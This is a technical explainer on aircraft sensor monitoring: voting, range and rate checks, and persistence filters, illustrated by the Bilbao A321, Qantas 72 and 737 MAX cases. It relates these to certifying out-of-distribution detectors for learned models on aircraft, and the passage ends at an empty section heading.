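# Avionics sensor monitoring and out-of-distribution detection for learned models

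## What must an input monitor on an aircraft do?

An input monitor is a function that decides, while a system runs, whether the system may use incoming data. Aircraft have long needed input monitors because flight computers act on measurements of airspeed, altitude, attitude, and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) without a pilot checking them first. A wing stalls when its angle of attack is too large, so many airliners automatically lower the nose when the measured angle grows too large. Computers called air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) calculate these measurements from sensor signals. Airliners often carry three ADIRUs so that the flight computers can compare their outputs.

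Engineers now also want to use learned models on aircraft, for instance to interpret camera images. A learned model's behaviour comes from its training data, and on inputs unlike that data its output may be badly wrong without any outward sign. To guard against this, machine-learning researchers have built out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score how unlike the training data an input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An OOD detector is therefore an input monitor too, and anyone who wants to put one on an airliner will have to satisfy the authorities that certify the older kind, chiefly the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

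A flight from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 shows how hard a fault can be for the older kind of monitor to detect. According to Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off in rain. About eight minutes later, at an outside temperature of −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place and began giving a constant reading of about 4.5°. That reading is normal for a climb, and for some minutes nothing happened. But the angle at which the A321's stall protection activates falls as the aircraft speeds up, and by Mach 0.675 it had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection became active and pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick back through three quarters of its travel, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took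 over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off.

The A321's flight computers monitor for this by comparing each angle-of-attack value with the mean of all three and rejecting a unit that differs too much. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the healthy unit. The crew held the stick back for most of the next hour while they exchanged messages with technicians on the ground. They switched off the healthy unit, which changed nothing, and then one of the units with a frozen vane, which put the flight controls into a mode with fewer protections and fixed the problem.

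The monitor must also reach its verdict on the data in time. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, calls for warnings while the aircraft and crew can still prevent the worst outcome. On the A321, about 45 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the commander taking the controls. But a monitor that reacts instantly can mistake sensor noise for a fault, so designers often add a persistence filter, a rule that a discrepancy must last a set time before the monitor acts on it. The filter also delays the monitor's response to real faults.

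The system must then respond appropriately to the alarm. It can discard the source and continue with the others, switch to a different measurement or function, or hand the problem to the crew. Handing over is the weakest option if the crew cannot tell what has gone wrong. The A321 pilots searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted.

### Faults and novel inputs

A "bad input" can be either a sensor fault or a novel input. In a sensor fault, the signal misreports the world, as it did with the frozen vanes. A novel input is accurate, but the learned model that receives it was never trained on anything similar.

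Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, give a good example of novelty. They flew a drone in place of an air taxi, with a learned model that searched the camera picture for people on the landing site. They defined the model's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the operating conditions, with their ranges and distributions, that its developers designed it for. EASA's draft guidance makes monitoring the ODD an objective. The ODD for this model covered altitudes from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of straight down. The drone itself had wider limits, up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second. At 80 metres, the camera would still work perfectly and the picture would be accurate, but a person would cover far fewer pixels than in the training images,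 and the model might miss them.

An input can also be novel inside the ODD. A picture taken at 30 metres, slowly and from straight above, satisfies all of those limits even if the ground surface is absent from the training set. The ODD limits only the conditions that engineers thought to name, whereas an OOD detector compares the input with the training data.

A sensor fault affects every system that reads the sensor, but an input is novel only relative to a particular model. The picture from 80 metres would be routine for a model trained at that height. Redundancy, the main defence against faults, gives little protection against novelty, because three healthy cameras pointed at the same unfamiliar scene will produce matching images. Switching to another camera will not help, so the aircraft needs some other way of doing the job.

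The two problems can also occur together. If the drone's altimeter sticks at 40 metres while the drone climbs to 80, the false altitude stays inside the ODD and a monitor that relies on it gives no alarm, even as the pictures become less like the training data. A fogged lens causes both problems in a single signal. The picture misrepresents the ground and probably resembles nothing in the training set, so an OOD detector might well catch the fault.

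Many faulty readings look normal. A reading of 4.5° passes any reasonable range check, and it would probably also pass an OOD detector that scored each value on its own. The problem with the A321's frozen vanes was that their readings did not change for about an hour and a half. To detect that, a monitor needs the signal's recent history or other measurements that should change with it.

### False alarms and missed detections

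A false alarm occurs when the monitor flags an input that was fit to use. A missed detection occurs when the monitor doesn't flag an unfit input, or flags it too late to help.

| | Input fit to use | Input not fit to use |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | False alarm | Correct detection |
| No alarm, or alarm too late | Correct acceptance | Missed detection |

The A321's monitor made both errors on one flight, missing two frozen vanes and raising a false alarm on the working one. It compared each channel with the mean of all three. If the two frozen channels read 4.5° and the healthy channel reads *d* degrees less, the mean is *d*/3 below the frozen readings and 2*d*/3 above the healthy one. The healthy channel is therefore always twice as far from the mean and reaches the rejection threshold first.

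Missed detections can be fatal. In 2008 an A320 crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Water had entered two of its angle-of-attack sensors during rinsing three days earlier. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze at altitude and stopped the vanes from moving, and the crew did not know they were stuck.

A false alarm usually does less immediate harm than a missed detection, but it removes a healthy source and leaves the aircraft closer to losing the function altogether. It may also disconnect the autopilot or remove a protection, and the crew must work out what happened, perhaps during an approach. Crews who get many false alarms may start to discount the true ones. In the air-taxi case, an alarm over an empty landing site could cause the aircraft to abandon its landing and divert. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to assess nuisance alerts as well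 as failures to warn, and to make false detections as unlikely as current technology allows.

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more bad inputs but also rejects more good ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and aviation has an established method for assessing that harm.

### Severity classes and probability targets

Regulators do not set a single permitted error rate for monitors. They ask what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it, assign it to a severity class, and derive the permitted probability from the class. The FAA uses these values:

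| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

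The average is the expected number of occurrences over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. For scale, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) classified the 2008 Qantas flight 72 upset, which injured at least 119 people, as hazardous.

The figure for catastrophic failures rests on rough estimates. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ each. Nobody can confirm such a rate by flight testing, because a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would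 need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts, and the calculation depends heavily on those parts failing independently.

This is one reason for a second rule, that no single failure may have a catastrophic result, however improbable the failure is. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two vanes that freeze about a minute apart in the same cold air look very much like a single failure by this definition.

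How a manufacturer classes a failure therefore matters, and the class can rest on an assumption about how pilots will respond. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that took its input from one sensor and pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. On the flight before the Lion Air crash of October 2018, that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), and the same sequence recurred the next day and killed 189 people. The hazard assessment had classed the malfunction as only major. It assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, and Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about crew response were wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Because the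 single-failure rule covers catastrophic conditions, classing the malfunction as major allowed a design with one sensor.

For a monitor, the targets turn into a limit on missed detections. Guidance published with EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* offers a concrete case: the probability that a pilot's attitude display is dangerously wrong without a warning should be extremely remote, the term for 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Dangerously wrong generally means an error of more than 5° in pitch or 10° in roll. If faults and misses are independent, then

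P(wrong and no warning) = P(fault) × P(miss, given a fault).

Suppose the attitude source develops a dangerous fault once in 10,000 flight hours. The monitor may then miss at most one fault in a thousand. If an unannounced fault were catastrophic, the limit would be one in 100,000.

The monitor itself can also fail silently. If that hidden failure could combine with another failure to cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most 1/1,000. A monitor that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

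### Why design errors get levels instead of probabilities

These calculations suit hardware that breaks at random. Engineers can count failures across thousands of identical units, estimate a rate and combine the rates of independent parts. They list the ways each part can fail, with the rate and effect of each, in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Even for hardware, this list is often incomplete. The FAA acknowledges that an exhaustive part-by-part FMEA is not feasible for modern microcircuits, and warns that analysts typically record only the dominant failure modes. One obscure mode it describes is an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor on the affected signal.

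A design error, by contrast, is present in every copy from the first day, has no effect until certain conditions arise, and then produces the same wrong result each time. A second computer running the same software has the same error, so multiplying the two failure rates doesn't give the chance that both fail. Testers can look for such errors in a simple device by trying every case, but complex systems have too many states for that.

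Certification therefore examines how the system was developed. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines development assurance as the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The design assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous that work must be, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Nobody has measured a design-error rate of 10⁻⁹ at level A. In a reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA said that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process. Airbus had objected to treating assurance levels as safety objectives, and EASA accepted the objection only in part.

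Learned models fit awkwardly into this division. When a network misreads a novel image, nothing has broken, and every copy of the network would misread the same image, so the mistake looks like a design error. But how often it happens depends on how often the aircraft encounters such images, as with gusts or lightning. For hazards like those, the FAA lets manufacturers combine the probability of the event with the probability that the protection fails. Doing the same for novel inputs would require a defensible estimate of how often they occur, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one for inputs that nobody has yet collected. The process standards do not fill this gap either. Torens and colleagues point out that DO-178, the usual standard for airborne software, does not account for a model's dependence on its data.

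### Three tests

The requirements so far amount to three tests, which apply to a comparison of vanes and to an OOD detector alike.

The first requirement is reliability. The probability per flight hour that a harmful input gets through without a timely alarm, including when the monitor itself has failed, must be low enough for the severity class of the consequences.

Second, the developer needs coverage evidence, which means a reasoned account of how inputs can go wrong and evidence that the monitor catches each case. The FMEA provides an imperfect starting list for a sensor, but novel inputs have no parts list from which to build one.

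The third test is false-alarm control. The monitor must be shown to reject good inputs no more often than the aircraft and crew can tolerate. This limit must hold in real operations, including in unusual but harmless weather and locations. A false-alarm rate measured on images held out from the training data could be much lower than the rate in operation.

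## How do conventional sensor checks work?

Aircraft computers put each sensor reading through several simple checks in turn, because each check catches faults that the others miss. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published the monitoring rules for the Airbus A330 and A340 after it investigated the 2008 Qantas upset. On these aircraft, each of the three primary flight control computers reads all three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs).

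### Checks on a single source

An ADIRU tests itself and sends the result along with its data. Under ARINC 429, a common standard for data links between aircraft systems, each reading travels as a 32-bit word. Eight bits name the quantity, two identify the source or destination, and 19 carry the value. Two more form the sign/status matrix, which has four settings:

- normal operation
- functional test, which is valid only on the ground
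- no computed data, when the unit cannot calculate a reliable value for some reason other than its own failure
- failure warning

The last bit is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that every word contains an odd number of 1s. In flight, the receiver uses a reading only if

status = normal operation, and the number of 1s is odd.

The parity bit detects a single corrupted bit, but two corrupted bits cancel out and the word passes the check. The status setting covers only the faults that the unit's self-tests can find. For example, each A330 angle-of-attack sensor has two independent outputs, and the ADIRU processes the data only if they agree. This comparison catches a fault in one output circuit, but if the vane freezes, both outputs give the same wrong angle and the ADIRU sends the reading with a normal status.

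Next comes the range check:

x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max.

A range check catches impossible values, such as the full-scale reading that a broken wire can produce. The limits have to allow for emergencies as well as normal flight, so a reading can be far wrong and still fall within them. The A330 normally flies at angles of attack between 1° and 10°, and at 2° to 3° in cruise. Its computers keep the stall protection available as long as the angle they are using lies between −10° and +30°. A false reading of 20° in cruise would pass that check.

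A rate check compares each reading with the one before. If Δt is the time between samples and r is the fastest plausible rate of change, the computer accepts sample k only if

|x_k − x_(k−1)| ≤ r·Δt.

Designers can limit the change instead of rejecting the sample, so that the output y moves towards the new reading by at most r·Δt per sample. With a limit of 10° per second and a sample every 40 milliseconds, a one-sample spike from 5° to 50° moves the output only to 5.4°. But if a 20° error gets into the output, the limiter takes two seconds to remove it. Slow drifts and frozen readings pass both versions of the check.

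A check for frozen readings raises an alarm when the signal changes too little. A dead data link is easy to catch this way. *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) describes a NASA design that declares a channel failed if its time stamp has not changed for about a second. A frozen vane is much harder to catch, because a healthy vane in steady cruise also gives a nearly constant angle.

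### Comparison, median selection and rejection

With three readings of the same quantity, a computer can sort them and use the middle one as a reference. In outline, the general A330/A340 rule is:

```
every 40 ms:
    use = sources not latched out and not flagged invalid
    m = median of x[i] over use
    for each source i in use:
        if |x[i] - m| > threshold:
            time[i] = time[i] + 40 ms
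        else:
            time[i] = 0
        if time[i] > confirmation time:
            latch source i out for the rest of the flight
    output = m
```

The confirmation time for angle of attack is one second. Angle of attack is also the only quantity for which the A330 replaces the last line with a more complicated calculation. When the computers reject a source, they reject the whole air data part or the whole inertial part of the ADIRU. If they reject a unit's angle of attack, they therefore also stop using its airspeed and altitude. The rejection itself does not trigger a crew warning.

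The last line, median selection, protects the aircraft before the monitor decides anything. If one source is wrong by any amount, the median still lies within the range of the two good readings. The median is wrong, however, if two sources are wrong in the same direction.

Some designs use a weighted average of the readings instead. *Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System* (Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri, 2013) describes an industrial scheme that gives the median a weight of one half and each of the other two readings a quarter. This averages out some noise, but a faulty source can shift the output until the monitor removes it.

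The timer in the pseudocode is the persistence filter. It filters out brief noise, but also real faults whose error keeps returning to zero. For example, if a faulty sensor adds an error that oscillates at half a cycle per second or faster, the error passes through zero at least once a second. The timer therefore keeps resetting and never passes one second, however large the oscillation.

A counter with a memory does better. In the conventional monitor described by Oosterom, Babuška and Verbruggen (2002), in *Soft Computing Applications in Aircraft Sensor Management and Flight Control Law Reconfiguration*, the count rises by two for each sample outside the threshold and falls by one for each sample inside, but never below zero. If a fraction p of the samples falls outside, the average change per sample is

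2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

so the count climbs towards rejection whenever more than a third of the samples are bad. Oscillations smaller than the threshold still escape. For those, Berdjag and colleagues built a detector that also looks for a regular rhythm in the discrepancies. In simulations of an airliner whose angle-of-attack signal oscillated by 0.5° or 1°, it found the faulty one of three sensors within 0.07 to 0.63 seconds.

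Latching stops an intermittent source from returning, but it makes any false alarm permanent for that flight. One voter that Davis tested instead fails a channel after 20 bad samples, or one second, and readmits it after 40 consecutive good ones. Davis treats a lone spike as a "soft" fault, which the computer should ignore for that sample only, and reserves permanent rejection for faults such as a constant offset or a drift.

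### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the true angle of attack is 5.0° and three sources, A, B and C, read 4.9°, 5.0° and 5.1°. Source C then starts to drift upwards by 0.5° per second. The threshold is 2° and the confirmation time is one second.

| Time | Source C | Median | Half-and-quarter blend | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.1° | 5.00° | 5.00° | 5.00° |
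| 2.0 s | 6.1° | 5.00° | 5.25° | 5.33° |
| 3.8 s (threshold reached) | 7.0° | 5.00° | 5.48° | 5.63° |
| 4.8 s (source rejected) | 7.5° | 5.00° | 5.60° | 5.80° |
| Next sample, average of A and B | – | 4.95° | 4.95° | 4.95° |

Source C starts 0.1° above the median, so it reaches the threshold after (2 − 0.1)/0.5 = 3.8 seconds, and the computer rejects it a second later. By then the plain average is 0.8° too high, while the median has not changed.

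Rejection also makes the output jump. The average falls by 0.85° from one sample to the next, while the median falls by only 0.05°. When Oosterom and colleagues simulated a drifting pitch-rate sensor in a small jet with a conventional voter, the rejection visibly disturbed the elevators and the aircraft's vertical acceleration.

Comparing each source with the average would also delay detection. Source C would pull the average toward its own reading, so the monitor would reject it at 6.7 seconds instead of 4.8.

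In general, a source that drifts at a rate r gets as far from the median as

threshold + r × confirmation time

before the computer removes it, which is 2.5° here. An engineer can work this out before the aircraft flies and check that the aircraft can tolerate it. Note that a source whose drift stops at 1.9° stays in use indefinitely, so the aircraft has to tolerate that as well.

### Setting the threshold and the confirmation time

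Healthy sensors never agree exactly, so the threshold has to allow for their normal differences. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* how engineers set this threshold for comparisons inside Airbus flight control computers. The engineers add up the known tolerances, including sensor inaccuracy, mechanical adjustment and differences in timing. They then assess how errors too small for the monitor to detect would affect the aircraft's handling and structure.

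For angle of attack, the position of the sensors adds another term. When an aircraft sideslips, its nose points to one side of its flight path, and the air meets the vanes on the left and right of the fuselage at different angles. An invented budget for two healthy vanes might look like this:

| Cause | Largest normal difference |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy of the two sensors | 0.6° |
| Mounting errors | 0.2° |
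| Sideslip | 0.7° |
| Timing: 10° per second × 0.04 s | 0.4° |
| Total | 1.9° |

This would justify the 2° threshold in the worked example, with almost nothing to spare.

The timing term arises because the computers sample a changing signal at slightly different moments. Airbus deliberately leaves the clocks of the A330's computers unsynchronised, and according to the ATSB the slightly different samples make the monitoring more robust. They also require a wider threshold. Several of the voters in Davis reduce the timing term by using each signal's slope to project all the readings to a common time, though slopes calculated from noisy readings are also noisy.

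Adding up worst-case errors can give a very wide threshold, since the worst cases seldom coincide. The alternative is to set the threshold statistically. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, the shuttle's engineers allowed each reading to stray three standard deviations (3σ) from normal, and allowed two compared readings to differ by √2 × 3σ. The factor is √2 because the difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation √2 times that of each reading. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a healthy pair exceeds this limit about once in 370 samples. At 25 samples a second, that would happen about every 15 seconds, so the threshold is usable only with a persistence filter.

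False alarms that get past the filter come mainly from sustained conditions that the engineers left out of the budget or underestimated. A sideslip, for example, can last for several seconds and push every sample in the same direction. If each sample's error were independent of the last, the chance of 25 excesses in a row would be around 10⁻⁶⁴.

In the worked example, halving the threshold to 1° would move the rejection from 4.8 seconds to 2.8 seconds. But sideslip and sensor inaccuracy can together make two healthy vanes' readings differ by 1.3°, so a sideslip lasting more than a second could then make the monitor reject a healthy vane. Cutting the confirmation time to 0.2 seconds would move the rejection to 4.0 seconds, but a half-second gust on one side of the nose might then trigger a rejection.

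Sometimes no threshold is satisfactory. For some shuttle systems, the vehicle could not tolerate a 3σ error, so engineers lowered the threshold at the risk of more false alarms. They also had to calculate many of the standard deviations from theory because they had too little test data. Berdjag and colleagues add that thresholds must suit every flight situation, which requires long and costly experiments.

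Designers can also delay the function that uses the data. Below 500 feet, where a false nose-down command would be most dangerous, the A330's stall protection acts only if the angle stays too high for two seconds. That gives the one-second monitor time to remove a single source that is stuck at a high value.

### What voting assumes

These checks work only if the majority of channels is right, which requires the channels to fail independently and measure the same quantity.

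The chance that two sensors fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. If each of three sensors fails once in 10,000 flight hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 × 10⁻⁸. If 1% of a sensor's failures have a cause that also disables a neighbour, such as ice, the chance rises to about 10⁻⁶, over thirty times higher. When Airbus assessed the A330 and A340, it recognised that two matching wrong angles of attack would outvote the correct one. Using the ADIRU makers' failure analyses, it calculated the probability of this as below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A shared cause can undermine such a calculation, as when two vanes froze on the A321 from Bilbao, a different Airbus type.

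Faults can also accumulate unnoticed. The shuttle's rate gyros read close to zero for most of their time in orbit, so a gyro stuck at zero looked healthy, even when the system compared all four. If two had failed this way, the next manoeuvre could have made the system reject the two that still worked. The first fix prevented the wrong rejections, but the system then switched between gyros so often that it fed noise into the flight controls and wasted thruster fuel. NASA describes the final solution as immensely more complex than the original.

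Sensors can break the second condition even when they work perfectly. The A330 and A340 have one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. On a test flight of an A340 in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the left one, which was correct. None of the earlier reviews, simulations or safety assessments had shown any need to change the algorithm. In response, Airbus gave angle of attack its special calculation.

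### Two channels

With two sources, a computer can detect a disagreement but has no majority to show which one is wrong:

if |x₁ − x₂| ≤ threshold, output (x₁ + x₂)/2; otherwise reject both.

In the system Oosterom and colleagues describe, the flight controls then switch to a mode that does not need the signal. Berdjag and colleagues describe a version that keeps using the last good value, which can be accurate only until the aircraft's motion changes.

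Losing both sources is acceptable if the aircraft can do without the function that uses them. The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, and its redesigned software compares them. Satcom Guru's *aoa vane must have failed boeing fix* (2019) reproduces Boeing's description of the software, which prevents MCAS from activating if the vanes differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps retracted. The FAA (2022) reports that tests confirmed acceptable stall behaviour with and without MCAS, so switching it off is a safe response. The comparison would not detect the fault if both vanes froze at the same angle.

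A function that the aircraft cannot lose needs more sensors. A voting system with n sensors loses the signal after n − 1 failures, when the last two sensors disagree. With the failure rate assumed above, three sensors would lose the signal at about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is above the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic failures. Four sensors would lose it only after three failures, at about 4 × 10⁻¹² per flight hour. For a similar reason, Oosterom and colleagues specify four sensors for pitch rate, whose loss would be catastrophic in their aircraft.

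### Checking against a computed value

Engineers can also check a sensor against a value calculated from different kinds of sensor, a method called analytical redundancy. In steady, wings-level flight through still air,

angle of attack ≈ pitch attitude − climb angle, where sin(climb angle) = vertical speed / airspeed.

If the nose points 5.5° above the horizon and the aircraft is climbing at 3.5°, the angle of attack should be about 2°. Three vanes frozen at 4.5° would match one another but fail this check by 2.5°.

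When only one inertial unit is left to supply the pitch rate, Airbus computers check it against separate accelerometers, according to Briere and colleagues. They estimate the load factor (lift divided by weight) from the pitch rate and compare it with the accelerometer reading. In a steady pull-up, the load factor is roughly 1 + Vq/g, where V is the speed, q the pitch rate in radians per second and g gravitational acceleration. At 230 metres per second, an error of 1° per second in the pitch rate changes the estimate by about 0.4, which is easy to detect.

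When two sensors disagree, a computed value can also serve as a third reading to compare them with. Oosterom and colleagues use one to identify the faulty sensor of a pair and to detect a failure when only one sensor remains. A patented design, *Dual channel signal selection and fault detection system*, feeds a computed signal into a median selector as the third input.

The 737 MAX is getting a system that checks its angle-of-attack vanes. Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up* reports that EASA made the system a condition of the MAX's return to service. It derives an angle of attack from five other aircraft parameters and constantly compares it with the two vanes. It also checks how the vanes behave in particular phases of flight. For example, a healthy vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, so a vane that stays still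 then is suspect, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). The monitor may therefore catch a stuck vane before cruise, when a constant reading would look normal. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports that the 737-10 finished its planned certification flights, which covered the new system, in July 2026. US law will require every 737 MAX to have the system or an equivalent within three years of the 737-10's certification, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

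The formula can also be fitted to recorded data instead of derived from physics. In a doctoral thesis, Cazes uses partial least squares, a statistical method, to fit a formula that estimates air data from inertial measurements. The accuracy of such an estimate is limited by the range of flights in the recorded data.

Computed values are usually less accurate than direct measurements. If an aircraft flying at 130 metres per second meets air rising at 5 metres per second, its true angle of attack increases by about 2.2° before its attitude or climb angle changes. The formula misses that increase, so a monitor that uses it needs a wider threshold or a longer confirmation time than one that compares vanes. The calculation must also not rely on inputs that can fail for the same reason as the sensor it checks. For example, the formula above uses airspeed, and the icing that freezes a vane can also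 block the probes that measure airspeed.

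## How have conventional checks failed in service?

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth in clear weather when one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began to send false values among correct ones. Two minutes later, the A330's flight control computers pushed the nose down, although the other two units worked normally throughout. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau took three years to establish why the system failed to handle one faulty unit, which a system with three should easily do.

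The unit had failed in a way nobody had listed, and two of the checks on its data interacted badly. Other aircraft have had problems because one cause disabled several sensors together, or because software started using a failed sensor again.

### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the first false values. The crew then received a stream of stall warnings, overspeed warnings and fault messages, most of them spurious, but no instruction to switch off the faulty unit's air data. The aircraft then pitched to 8.4° nose-down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. More than 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and almost everyone unrestrained hit the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

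The ADIRU was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. The size of the spikes fits this explanation. ARINC 429 links usually code altitude as a fraction of 131,072 feet and angles as a fraction of 180°, so an altitude of 37,000 feet with an angle-of-attack label would read

37,000 / 131,072 × 180° ≈ 50.8°.

The flight recorder shows spikes of 50.6°.

The unit's self-tests missed the problem. They checked the range of each value before the stage where the mix-up occurred, and the angle-of-attack spikes were within range anyway. In fast, level flight the unit also compared angle of attack with pitch attitude and treated a difference of 0.6° as a fault. But the same failure made the unit mark its attitude data as invalid, which would have disabled that comparison. Even a working comparison would only have sent a message to the maintenance system.

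The spikes therefore reached the flight control computers with a normal status. For angle of attack, these computers did not use the median. They averaged source 1, on the left of the fuselage, with source 2, on the right, and followed three rules:

- In normal operation, the output moves towards the average at a limited rate.
- If source 1 or source 2 differs too much from the median of all three, the computer holds the last good output for 1.2 seconds.
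- When the hold ends, the computer takes the current average of sources 1 and 2 for one sample, with no comparison against the median and no rate limit. It then returns to normal operation.

The one-second persistence filter ran alongside these rules. The hold was slightly longer than the filter's confirmation time, so before the hold ended, the filter would latch out a source that stayed wrong, and a single short spike would be over. The design failed if one spike started the hold and a second was present when the hold ended, with neither lasting the full second the filter needed to reject the source.

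Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with these values:

| Time since first spike began | Source 1 | Source 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| First spike over, before 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| About 1.6 s, second spike over | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling from 26° at the limited rate |

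The figure of 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. In response to it, the stall protection moved the elevators 4° nose-down, and a second function, which counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6°. The total of 10° was close to the most that the two functions could command. A spike above 57.7° would have done less harm, because the average would have passed 30° and the computers would have switched the stall protection off.

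The rate limit didn't apply to the sample that caused the jump, but it slowed the return to the true value. About 0.4 seconds of false data kept the two functions active for 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

The computers' self-checks did not prevent a second pitch-down. Each computer has two channels, which sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and so calculated different elevator positions. This mismatch caused the computer in charge to classify itself as faulty and hand over to another, which ran the same algorithm. The aircraft entered a mode without the stall protection only after the second pitch-down, when enough of these handovers had occurred.

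### How the flaw got into the design

Airbus had first given the A330 and A340 the A320's algorithm, which had no hold. It added the hold as part of the remedy for the December 1991 test flight, on which two sensors on the right outvoted a correct one on the left. Engineers judged that the aircraft could rely on an old angle for at most 1.2 seconds while manoeuvring, so they made the computers take a fresh value, without checking it, before starting another hold. Without that rule, a run of spikes could have kept the aircraft flying on an increasingly outdated angle.

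In its safety assessment, Airbus did consider the relevant outcome, a false angle that commands a pitch-down that the crew cannot counteract. It classed this as hazardous but set itself the stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The only cause it found was the pair of matching wrong angles, whose probability it had estimated to be below that target. Airbus told the ATSB that it had also considered runaway values and spikes from a single ADIRU, and had concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of one ADIRU. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight.

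The ADIRU supplier's FMEA gave Airbus no reason to think otherwise. The supplier traced the effects of hardware failures one at a time and estimated rates for ten kinds of bad output, such as frozen values and drifts, for each of 53 quantities. One kind, "indeterminate output", was broad enough to include spikes, and the supplier estimated that it would affect angle of attack undetected 0.11 times per million flight hours. But the analysis did not discuss a value that repeatedly goes wrong and recovers, the pattern that mattered for the algorithm.

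According to the ATSB, engineers could probably have found the flaw without the FMEA by working through every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, especially at the transitions between them. That would be a huge task for a whole flight control system, but more realistic for one small change. A certifying authority was unlikely to find the flaw, since it would not normally look closely at a change of this kind.

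The same ADIRU had already malfunctioned on the same aircraft in September 2006, when it produced spurious stall warnings for half an hour. The algorithm handled the faulty data, and the flight path did not change. Ground tests found nothing wrong, and the unit went back into service.

### The service record and the repair

By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with one such upset, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. This rate is within the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures but about 36 times Airbus's own target. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the record is compatible both with meeting Airbus's target and with exceeding the certification limit.

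The upset rate also depends as much on the ADIRU as on the algorithm. The algorithm's flaw was present on every flight but stayed harmless because this model of ADIRU is known to have produced such spikes only three times in 128 million hours of operation. A different ADIRU model could have changed the upset rate without any change to the flight control software.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off the affected unit. When the fault appeared on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew shut down the unit's air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft had no upset. New software then removed the 1.2-second hold. The software still averages sources 1 and 2, but it adds comparisons among all three sources and checks each for oscillation, and it rejects an oscillating source for the rest of the flight. The ADIRU supplier tried to make the unit compare its outgoing labels and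 values with the expected ones. This slowed the unit's high-frequency tasks, so the supplier tightened an existing test of the data links instead.

### A failed sensor that came back

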